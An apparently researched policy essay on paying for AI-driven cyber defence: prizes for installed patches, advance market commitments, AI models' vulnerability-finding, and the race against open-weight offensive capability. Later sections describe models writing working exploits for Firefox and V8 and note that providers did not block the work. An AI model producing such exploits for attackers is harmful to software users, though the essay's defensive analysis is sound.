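Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, but the contest did not cover installing them. Announcing the winners, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, as reported in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. If that is right, cutting the 45 minutes to zero would barely shorten the time hospitals take to patch.

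### Scoring a prize for installed fixes

A prize could reward installation directly. For each fix, let N be the number of machines with the flaw, u the share repaired within 90 days, and u₀ the share that would normally have been repaired by then. The funder pays s for each extra machine protected and deducts d for each of the B machines that the patch breaks:

payment = s × N × (u − u₀) − d × B

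Suppose a flaw affects 200,000 machines, and 60 per cent would normally have the fix after 90 days. An entrant raises that to 75 per cent, so 30,000 more machines are safe. At $2 each, the entrant earns $60,000. If the patch breaks 400 machines and the deduction is $25 for each, the payment falls to $50,000. (All these figures are invented.)

Subtracting u₀ keeps entrants from collecting money for phones and browsers that update themselves, but u₀ is hard to estimate. The fairest method would be to randomly choose which web hosts or hospitals an entrant may help first, then compare them with the rest. Counting repaired machines is also difficult, as it was for PHP, and scanners can't see inside private networks. The funder would need spot checks and confidential reports from operators.

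It would also have to check that the fixes work. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team examined 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong, even though they had passed every automatic test.

However, human review looks affordable for a prize. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers spent two person-weeks on about 110 patches, or roughly 45 minutes each. The funder could also hold back half the payment for a year in case a fix proved incomplete, as one of PHP's fixes did.

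A flat payment per machine would steer entrants towards large cloud companies, where one agreement can get 100,000 servers updated. Paying more for a machine in a clinic or a small water system would correct that. Maintainers should get a share too, since they approve the patch and answer the complaints.

Web hosts, Linux distributors and medical device makers would probably win, because they can reach the machines, and a university team would do better working with them than competing against them. Since new flaws appear every month, the prize would have to run continuously, and would then resemble a standing promise to buy updates.

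## Could a promise to buy create a market for defensive tools?

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to subsidise its sales, if it meets a set standard. Like a prize, it costs the funder nothing if every supplier fails. But a typical prize pays once for an invention, while a commitment pays on each sale, so a supplier can't earn much from a tool that nobody wants.

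### How a commitment works

Suppose some governments and charities want an AI tool that patches infusion pumps and patient monitors in small hospitals. (The example and its figures are invented.) They would have to settle six things before anyone started work.

1. The standard. The tool must fix or block 90 per cent of the flaws that testers plant in ten common devices, without ever changing a drug dose.
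2. The price. A hospital pays $2,000 a year, which is about what it costs the supplier to serve it.
3. The subsidy. The sponsors add $8,000 a year for each hospital's first four years.
4. The cap. The subsidy stops at 2,500 hospitals, so the sponsors can never owe more than $80 million.
5. The later price. After the subsidy ends, the supplier has to keep serving those hospitals at $2,000 a year for another six years.
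6. The judge. An independent laboratory runs the tests, and the sponsors can't change the standard once suppliers have started.

The sponsors pay a generous price at first in exchange for a low price later. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the same exchange for vaccines.

A supplier will develop the tool if

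p × R > D

where p is the chance that the tool meets the standard, R is the committed revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and D is the cost of development. Say the tool would cost $30 million to develop and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The expected revenue is 0.4 × $80 million, or $32 million, so the project is just worth starting. If the supplier could earn only $10 million from the hospitals that can afford the tool unaided, the expected revenue without the commitment would be $4 million, and nobody would build it. ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme, by contrast, pays teams to develop such tools whether or not hospitals later buy them.

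The promise has to be binding because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Once the supplier has spent its $30 million, a large buyer can offer $2,100 a year, and the supplier is better off accepting than selling nothing. A supplier that expects this won't spend the $30 million. A binding promise fixes the terms before the supplier invests.

If a rival also has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the two would share the hospitals equally if both succeeded, each supplier's expected revenue falls to $25.6 million. A fund that attracts one supplier may therefore be too small to attract two. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that having several vaccine suppliers keeps prices down and prevents shortages, but dividing the money among them weakens the incentive to be first. Having two suppliers would also limit the damage from a bad update like CrowdStrike's,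 because it would reach only some of the hospitals.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and versions for poorer countries were in late trials. The main problem was getting companies to build enough production capacity.

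Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. A company that signed a ten-year contract could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the projected need of 200 million, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. Kremer and colleagues explain that the link to capacity is important because, with a plain subsidy on each dose, a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

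By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. The price later fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives. At the original prices, the vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life gained, which is very cheap.

They caution that this doesn't show what the commitment achieved, because the companies might have supplied poor countries anyway, later or at another price. The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, about 67 million fewer babies would have been immunised.

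That is one comparison between two different diseases, and all three economists helped to design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. I think the comparison is good evidence that the commitment sped up supply, but not a reliable measure of how much. The product was also nearly finished, so the scheme didn't test whether a promise to buy can lead to a new invention, which most defensive tools would need.

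Activists complained that the $3.50 price was more than the vaccine cost to make, and Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less. They calculate that offering $2 would still have been a mistake unless the risk of the companies refusing was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.5 to 25 per cent depending on what else the savings could have bought. For any funder buying a product worth far more than it costs, overpaying somewhat does much less harm than ending up without it.

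### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, is trying a purchase commitment for technology much further from the market. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started it in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. The total is now $1.8 billion, to be spent by 2040.

Frontier's terms are looser than Gavi's. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* fixes the budget but not the price or the number of tons, and more than 60 technical reviewers help assess the proposals. A supplier therefore has to persuade Frontier to sign a contract, rather than qualify for payment by meeting a published standard. The contract is usually an offtake agreement, under which the buyers pay an agreed price for each ton the supplier delivers. A smaller part of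 the money goes to early purchases from young companies.

By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* showed $679 million of contracts for about 1.84 million tons, an average of $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent, more than two-thirds of it since November 2025. The Canadian supplier NULIFE sold Frontier's members a first batch in 2024. After delivering more than half of it, NULIFE won a $44.2 million contract for another 122,000 tons by 2030 (Frontier, 2025).

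Construction is a more encouraging sign than deliveries. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* reports that its suppliers broke ground that year on plants able to remove another 1.4 million tons annually. These are Frontier's own figures, and there is no similar industry without a commitment to compare against, so the commitment's effect is even harder to isolate than the vaccine scheme's. Slow deliveries don't by themselves mean the commitment has failed, because the contracts run for years and buyers don't pay for undelivered tons under an offtake.

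Frontier's own worry is whether there will be enough demand afterwards, which it calls the "major question now" in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Every child needs the vaccine, and Gavi keeps buying it, whereas nobody needs a ton of carbon removal for themselves. A hospital's need for a defensive tool is somewhere in between, because it benefits from safer pumps but may still cancel the tool when money is short.

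### What carries over to defensive AI

Hospitals and small water systems resemble the countries that Gavi serves, because they need a product and can't pay enough to get anyone to develop it. The vaccine scheme required countries to show that they already reached 70 per cent of children with an older combined vaccine, which suggested that their clinics could deliver the new one. A similar rule might require a hospital to have an accurate list of its devices. This would keep sponsors from paying for tools that nobody could install, but it would also exclude many of the hospitals that most need help.

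Software costs almost nothing to copy, so its supply will be limited by the number of engineers available to connect it to each hospital's equipment. Sponsors could adapt Gavi's vaccine rule by giving each supplier a share of the fund in proportion to the number of hospitals it promises to connect every year. They should also pay for devices repaired rather than licences sold, or they may subsidise software that nobody uses.

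The standard is harder to set. A laboratory can test the pump tool as the example describes, but it would struggle to write an equally convincing test for a network detector. Vague standards also deter suppliers. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers added rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the published criteria but failed a subjective judgment, and nobody won the grand prize. A company with $30 million at stake would be at least as wary of unclear rules.

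Attackers also adapt to defensive tools, so a tool that passes this year may fail next year. The sponsors could require a fresh test before each annual payment. If the tool has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the three later tests, and a failure ends the payments, the supplier will collect about 86 per cent of the subsidy on average. Its expected revenue drops from $32 million to about $27.5 million, and the project is no longer worth starting. The sponsors would have to raise the fund to just over $87 million to keep the supplier interested.

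General models create the opposite risk, that the tool works but nobody needs it any more. Kremer and colleagues discuss this risk for vaccines, where a commitment might produce an excellent malaria vaccine just after scientists had wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. They propose making the buyer pay something. A country won't pay even a small amount for a vaccine it doesn't need, and if it doesn't buy, the donors owe nothing. The hospital's $2,000 serves the same purpose in the example.

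Requiring a payment from the hospital protects the sponsors by moving the risk of obsolescence to the supplier. If there is a one-in-four chance that hospitals will prefer a general model by the time the tool is ready, the supplier's expected revenue is $24 million, and the fund would have to exceed $100 million before any supplier started work. Sponsors who dropped the hospital's payment could offer a smaller fund, but they might then spend it on an obsolete tool.

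A better protection is to define the standard by results. A hospital engineer's software that runs a general model would qualify if it repaired the pumps safely, and the sponsors would still get the repairs they wanted. But they could then pay far too much. If a new model makes the tool possible for $1 million, its supplier could still claim $80 million. Sponsors could reduce that risk by asking suppliers to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept, or by committing the money in yearly rounds.

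Yearly rounds would also help with speed. The vaccine scheme took three years to go from pledge to first contract, and UPGRADE's flaw-finding projects became outdated in less time.

### What people have proposed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists advance market commitments as one way to encourage companies to build defences. However, no such commitment seems to be in force for a tool that protects software, and the best-known American proposals take other forms.

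The proposal that sounds most similar comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, asked Congress in April for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits. The government would share the cost of using the most advanced general models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. These models already exist, so the programme would be a subsidy for use, not an advance commitment. With a one-to-one match, a utility that spent $50,000 would get $100,000 worth of work, but one with nothing to spend would get nothing. There is no public sign that Congress has created the programme.

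IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) is much bigger, at $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for open-source security and $1 billion for quick grants to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for the people defending critical infrastructure. IFP explains the gap as a supporter of commitments would, arguing that start-ups ignore these defenders because they are poor and scattered, but it proposes push funding. IFP also wants AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap model use for five years, for any accredited tool that defenders are actively using. This comes closer to a commitment because the support depends on use, but it covers only a tool's running costs.

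The federal government has so far chosen to provide tools itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to make it easier for critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and local utilities, to get security tools and advanced models, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that CISA must expand AI-enabled defensive tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want a federal strategy to give these operators access to leading models. All of this could help, but none of it guarantees revenue to a developer who builds a missing tool.

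Pooled purchasing, in which many small buyers negotiate as one, can lower the price of existing products. Gavi, which combined pooling with a commitment to buy, paid $2.90 for a vaccine dose that cost some lower-income countries in the Americas $12 or more.

If hospitals form a buying pool after the supplier has invested, they make the hold-up problem worse, because a single large buyer can push the price down further than 200 separate hospitals could, and future suppliers will take that into account. If the same pool signs before development starts, its size makes the promise to buy more valuable. A hospital group should therefore negotiate hard for detectors already on sale, but commit to a price in advance for a tool that nobody sells yet.

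For biological defence, the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness* proposes that a government working group choose vaccine targets. Companies would promise to supply many doses at a fixed price in return for a federal subsidy on each dose, and could win prizes for reaching technical goals along the way. This resembles the pneumococcal scheme but would also support earlier stages of development. It seems to remain a proposal, and the government still relies mostly on grants and stockpile contracts.

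rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that federal buyers should also look beyond drugs and vaccines to air filters, better respirators and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. That is a proposal about what to buy, and the government could carry it out through ordinary purchases or through a commitment.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes about $30 million over three years to develop chips that can prove how they were used, for example that an AI model passed a safety test. It includes no promise to buy the chips. Adding one might be fairly easy, because a few large cloud companies buy most advanced AI chips and can afford the feature. They could jointly promise to prefer chips that have it, without donor funding.

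The OpenAI Foundation could afford to sponsor a commitment to buy. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, and that its security work would concentrate on defenders with few resources. These grants are also push funding. Sponsoring the hypothetical hospital scheme would cost less than two-thirds of that sum, and almost nothing if no supplier passed the test.

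### Which tools fit

A promise to buy may work best for protective equipment against airborne disease. A laboratory can measure how many particles a respirator stops, and the same respirator works against a new virus, so the standard won't go out of date quickly. Better language models won't make the equipment obsolete, although AI may help to design it. A promise to buy also suits vaccines against virus families likely to cause a pandemic, provided the sponsors keep their word for ten years.

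The strongest candidate in software is the tool in the example, which produces and tests fixes for old medical devices or industrial controllers. The buyers are poor but easy to identify, and a laboratory can run the test on real equipment. The supplier would need manufacturers to cooperate, so the sponsors might do better to offer the subsidy to a manufacturer and a toolmaker together. I would start with a few device types and a two-year term, because nobody can predict with much confidence what general models will do for these devices in five years.

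A promise to buy suits detectors poorly because the test they would have to pass is weak. It makes little sense for DNA-screening software, because free versions already exist and a legal mandate to use them is needed more than a new invention. Tools that find software flaws are also plentiful. Open-source projects mostly lack people to check reports and approve patches, and sponsors can pay those people a salary now.

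## Will general models supply the defence without dedicated funding?

Tools that find software flaws are plentiful largely because general models have become good at finding them, so funders may not need to pay for narrow tools. AI companies train their models to read and write code because customers pay for that. If the models get better at finding and repairing flaws as their coding improves, those customers have already paid for most of the defence. The labs also sell this skill directly, and the systems from DARPA's contest mostly use a general model. A funder who spends two years on such a system may find that the next general model can do the same job from a one-paragraph instruction.

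Cheap scans do not remove the public-goods problem, because nobody saves anything until someone has checked the findings and repaired the code. Any of the 2,000 organisations that share the compression library could afford a scan like Contrast Security's, which cost $315. But Contrast estimates that checking the findings cost about 400 times as much, and at that price each organisation again waits for someone else to pay.

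### Where Mythos Preview got its skill

The best evidence for the byproduct argument is Claude Mythos Preview, the general model behind Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its security skills, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

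Anthropic's models improved abruptly at turning flaws in Firefox into working attacks. When Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model after Mythos Preview, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

Their method for finding new flaws was simple. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Claude about a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies then searched the most promising files. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw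 that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

The phrase "did not explicitly train" is compatible with a lot of security material in the general training data, such as published attacks and old patches. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and measured the effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real flaws. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5 per cent.

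About five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained after the cuts. That fits Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which credits the model's gains to much more training across hundreds of subject areas. But the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, so the removed data did matter. It may matter more if Moonshot missed some of the material when making the cuts. The test measured attacks, and nobody has published the same comparison for repairs.

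Labs can also deliberately reduce a model's security skills. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with this while training Claude Opus 4.7. General training may produce a skilled defender as a byproduct, but a lab worried about misuse has a reason to remove some of that skill from the models it sells to everyone.

### What the models have helped to fix

Mozilla has given the most detailed account of a large repair effort. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the model found 271 of the 423 for Firefox 150, and 180 of those were of high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview for other releases, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing.

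Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system filters out false alarms by making the model write and run a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw. Engineers first watched it work on small searches, then ran many copies at once, each on a single file. They also built software to remove duplicates, track the flaws and get the fixes released. Mozilla says this software has to suit each project's code and working practices, but that swapping in a new model afterwards is trivial.

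The effort still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, about one for every four bugs. By comparison, curl's security team has seven people.

An older design change gave Firefox some of its protection. Researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page to its own area, by tampering with objects that Firefox's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla froze those objects instead of fixing each flaw separately, and later saw in its logs that the AI had tried to tamper with them many times and failed. A change like this protects against flaws nobody has found yet, so it may be a better use of a grant than another search for flaws.

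On 13 October 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, more than it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Only one of the flaws was already under attack. The release shows that a large vendor will pay for this work without a subsidy, though we can't tell from it how many flaws remain.

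Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have also been able to scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at the normal price for model use. A person has to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

All of these organisations repair their own code, so their success is weak evidence of what a model would do for a library maintained by one volunteer.

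### Does it take the strongest model?

If cheap models can do the same work, funders can build good defensive tools without a lab's permission. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true", but he gave no test results in that post. The AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, called it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly.

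The most detailed challenge comes from AISLE, a company that makes an AI system for finding and patching flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a flaw in which the FreeBSD operating system copied data into a slot without properly checking the data's length. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a number so far out of range that the system's arithmetic treats it as both low and high. Only one of the eight fully identified it, and another rated the code "robust".

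Fort had already done much of the searching by isolating the right function. Most of the models also failed to notice when the flaw was fixed. When Fort showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 answers.

False alarms would be a serious problem when a model checks a whole program. As an invented example, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and a model spots all ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Someone then has to go through about 510 reports to find the ten real flaws. Software that runs the program and tries to trigger each suspected flaw can discard most of the false reports. This works very well for memory errors. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and every one was real. It works less well for mistakes in logic, such as a website that shows one customer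 another's invoices, because nothing crashes.

Fort concludes that the surrounding system matters more than the model, and AISLE has since produced better evidence for this. It released a simple scanner that searches entire codebases using small models. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's main system found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its own search. AISLE benefits from these results, and finding flaws that Anthropic missed doesn't prove that AISLE would have found as many as Anthropic did. Still, ordinary fuzzers found over half the planted flaws in DARPA's contest, which also suggests that cheap methods can find many flaws.

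*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model received a flaw and its patch, and had to write a working attack. All the models could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 in 21 cases, while no other model did so with the same software around it. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the academics behind the test checked the results.

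Defenders need this ability mostly to judge how dangerous a flaw is, as with PHP's memory problem. For most flaws, a cheap model and a good testing system may be enough.

Specialised training can also help. IBM trained small models for security work, and AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that they matched or beat the leading general models on several security tests. The models have four billion to 20 billion parameters, so a utility could run one on its own computers. But the tests don't show that the models would do well in a real control room.

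Trail of Bits found that medical devices are another case for specialised tools. Cybersecurity Dive describes the devices' compiled code, the form that machines run, as hard for AI to process because it looks nothing like ordinary language. Specialised tools may not keep their advantage, since Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could work out attacks on software without its source code.

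This makes a specialised model a riskier purchase than the software around it. Mozilla's pipeline became more useful when a better model came out, but a model trained for one job has to compete with each new release.

### Who was allowed in

Anthropic didn't sell Mythos Preview to the public, because it had no reliable way to stop attackers from using it. The launch partners Anthropic named in April 2026 were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

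In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

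Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a water system with 600 customers could hardly affect that many, though an attack on the companies that make its software might. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the water system gets the repair too, provided somebody installs it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the best security tools.

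Claude Fable 5 has since made a model of this class publicly available, but it blocks security work that could also help an attacker. Professionals who need fewer restrictions have to apply, and Anthropic has offered them three levels of access since October 2026.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. A customer would receive a list of suggested patches, for example, but couldn't ask the model to build an attack. Such a product is a narrow defensive tool. The labs' fear of misuse therefore gives them a reason to want narrow tools, which can deliver a strong model's work to people who aren't allowed to use the model directly.

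Defenders who rely on one lab also depend on decisions outside their control. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later lifted them, as Ji and Lohn recount in CyberScoop. A hospital's patching tool that used a restricted model could stop working until the controls were lifted. An open-weight model avoids that risk, although the best ones are some months behind the best closed models.

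### Why a lab would pay for defence

Ji and Lohn think AI companies have some reason to fund defence, because it improves their reputation and protects software they use themselves, "but only to a certain extent". Anthropic's behaviour fits that description. It says the 1,000 open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future.

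That incentive disappears for code the lab doesn't use. A lab would also get little publicity from helping a technician update 400 infusion pumps, whereas finding a 27-year-old flaw makes headlines. Finding flaws also advertises the product, and satisfied users may become customers. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. Although Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, whose own system is free, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on model use without realising it, a small utility would notice a bill that size.

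In August Anthropic announced another $35 million for open-source security, again in credits. The credits are meant for patching, automating repairs and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic also says it will gradually move its support towards fixing flaws and getting patches installed, though it can change that plan at any time. If it does make this move, outside funders will have less to do at those stages.

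### What money still has to buy

General models help most at the beginning of the process that protects a computer and least at the end:

| Step | What general models supply | What still needs money |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Plenty of findings in any source code that someone scans | Searches of device software and of neglected code with no large user |
| Confirm it | Demonstrations, especially of memory errors | People whom maintainers trust to judge severity |
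| Write the fix | Draft patches, good for simple flaws | Maintainers' time, and safety tests by device makers |
| Release it | Help with testing | Staff to package fixes for every supported version |
| Install it | Advice and some automation | Engineers, spare equipment and help for owners who don't know they are exposed |

The models can make the last step harder. Microsoft used to release about 100 fixes in a normal month. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of breaking something at a particular hospital. The chance that something breaks is then about 1 per cent in a month with 100 fixes and about 13 per cent in a month with 1,400. In the larger month, the hospital has good reason to test for longer, while attackers have 1,400 fixes to study. Krebs reports that the large batches are already straining companies' security teams.

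A general model might do some of this work if someone connected it to the hospital's systems. Anthropic says one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, so the model's uses extend beyond code. But the bank had staff who could give it the right information and act on the result, and a small hospital would still have to pay for an engineer.

The same goes for the bakery with an abandoned PHP site. Anthropic lists rebuilding old code in safer languages as something models like Mythos Preview can do, so the software to rebuild the order form may be nearly ready. But no lab or security company would earn much by finding the owner and answering the phone if the form breaks, so a grant could buy protection that better models alone won't provide.

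## Can defences be ready before offensive capability spreads?

A system's defences are ready in time only if its protection time is shorter than the lead, which is how long a capability stays with a few labs before an open-weight model matches it. The protection time is how long people take to find the flaws that the capability exposes, fix them and install the fixes. For example, help for a bakery with an old PHP site comes too late if anyone can already download a model that breaks into such sites.

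### How long does the lead last?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity, though some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests. Epoch combines cybersecurity test scores into one index and compares the best open-weight model with closed models that scored about the same. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it above GPT-5.4 (157 points, released in March) and just below two models released in April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165).

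That is the distance as of mid-October, but the lead itself was shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls. When the weights were due at the end of August, the closed models with similar scores were about five months old. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their estimate is roughly consistent with Epoch's scores.

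The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. It matched a closed model nearly seven months older on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how open or closed models would do against an alert security team.

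The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it as the time since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which may be one reason the general and cyber gaps can differ.

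All these figures compare public models. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would lengthen the lead for any defender they gave early access. Six months is still a slightly optimistic lead to plan around, because attackers might trick a closed model into helping them or steal it.

### How long would the repairs take?

Anthropic's Glasswing figures are the best public data on protection time for open-source code. On 2 November, about 32,900 candidate flaws had not yet reached a maintainer. Anthropic had reported about 21 a day since May, but Garrity's September counts suggest that the rate later rose to roughly 40. Reporting the rest would take a little over two years at 40 a day, or more than four years at 21 a day.

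Maintainers patch much more slowly, fixing a little over three flaws a day both before and after September. At that rate, they would need almost four years just to fix the nearly 4,500 flaws they already know about.

The table extends the calculation under different assumptions. It assumes the search for new flaws stops, although Anthropic's models were adding about 90 candidates a day.

| What maintainers patch | Flaws left | Patches a day | Time needed |
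|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | About 37,000 | 3.2 | More than 30 years |
| Only serious flaws | About 6,000 | 3.2 | About 5 years |
| Only serious flaws, with AI-written fixes tripling the pace | About 6,000 | 9.7 | About 20 months |
| Only the flaws attackers would use, if anyone could pick them | About 520 | 3.2 | About 5 months |

The estimate of 6,000 serious flaws assumes that about 17 per cent of candidates are serious, the proportion implied by the outside firms' checks in May. The tripled pace is a guess. It would require draft patches that save maintainers two-thirds of the work, which is plausible for simple flaws but doubtful for hard ones.

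The last row uses VulnCheck's figure that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Nobody can reliably identify those flaws in advance, and unreported candidates may differ from recorded vulnerabilities. But patching only the flaws that attackers would exploit would cut the protection time from 30 years to five months, so people who can judge which flaws are dangerous may shorten it more than another patch writer would.

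Patching the 6,000 serious flaws within six months would take about 33 patches a day, ten times the recent pace. That is conceivable, since Alpha-Omega expects its engineers to handle more than 6,000 findings in six months, though many of those will need no patch.

Maintainers may be able to work faster than the recent pace suggests, since many reports were only weeks old, but none of these figures includes the time it takes to install patches. If health care organisations really take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, a hospital patching at that pace would miss a six-month deadline even if every patch existed today.

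### What happens once a fix is public?

After the defenders' lead ends, each new patch starts a shorter race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw it fixes. Firefox is open source, so its fixes can appear in public code before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn those fixes into attacks without an expert's help.

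They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to send a file from the user's computer to the attacker. The quickest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. None of the companies running the model for them blocked the work.

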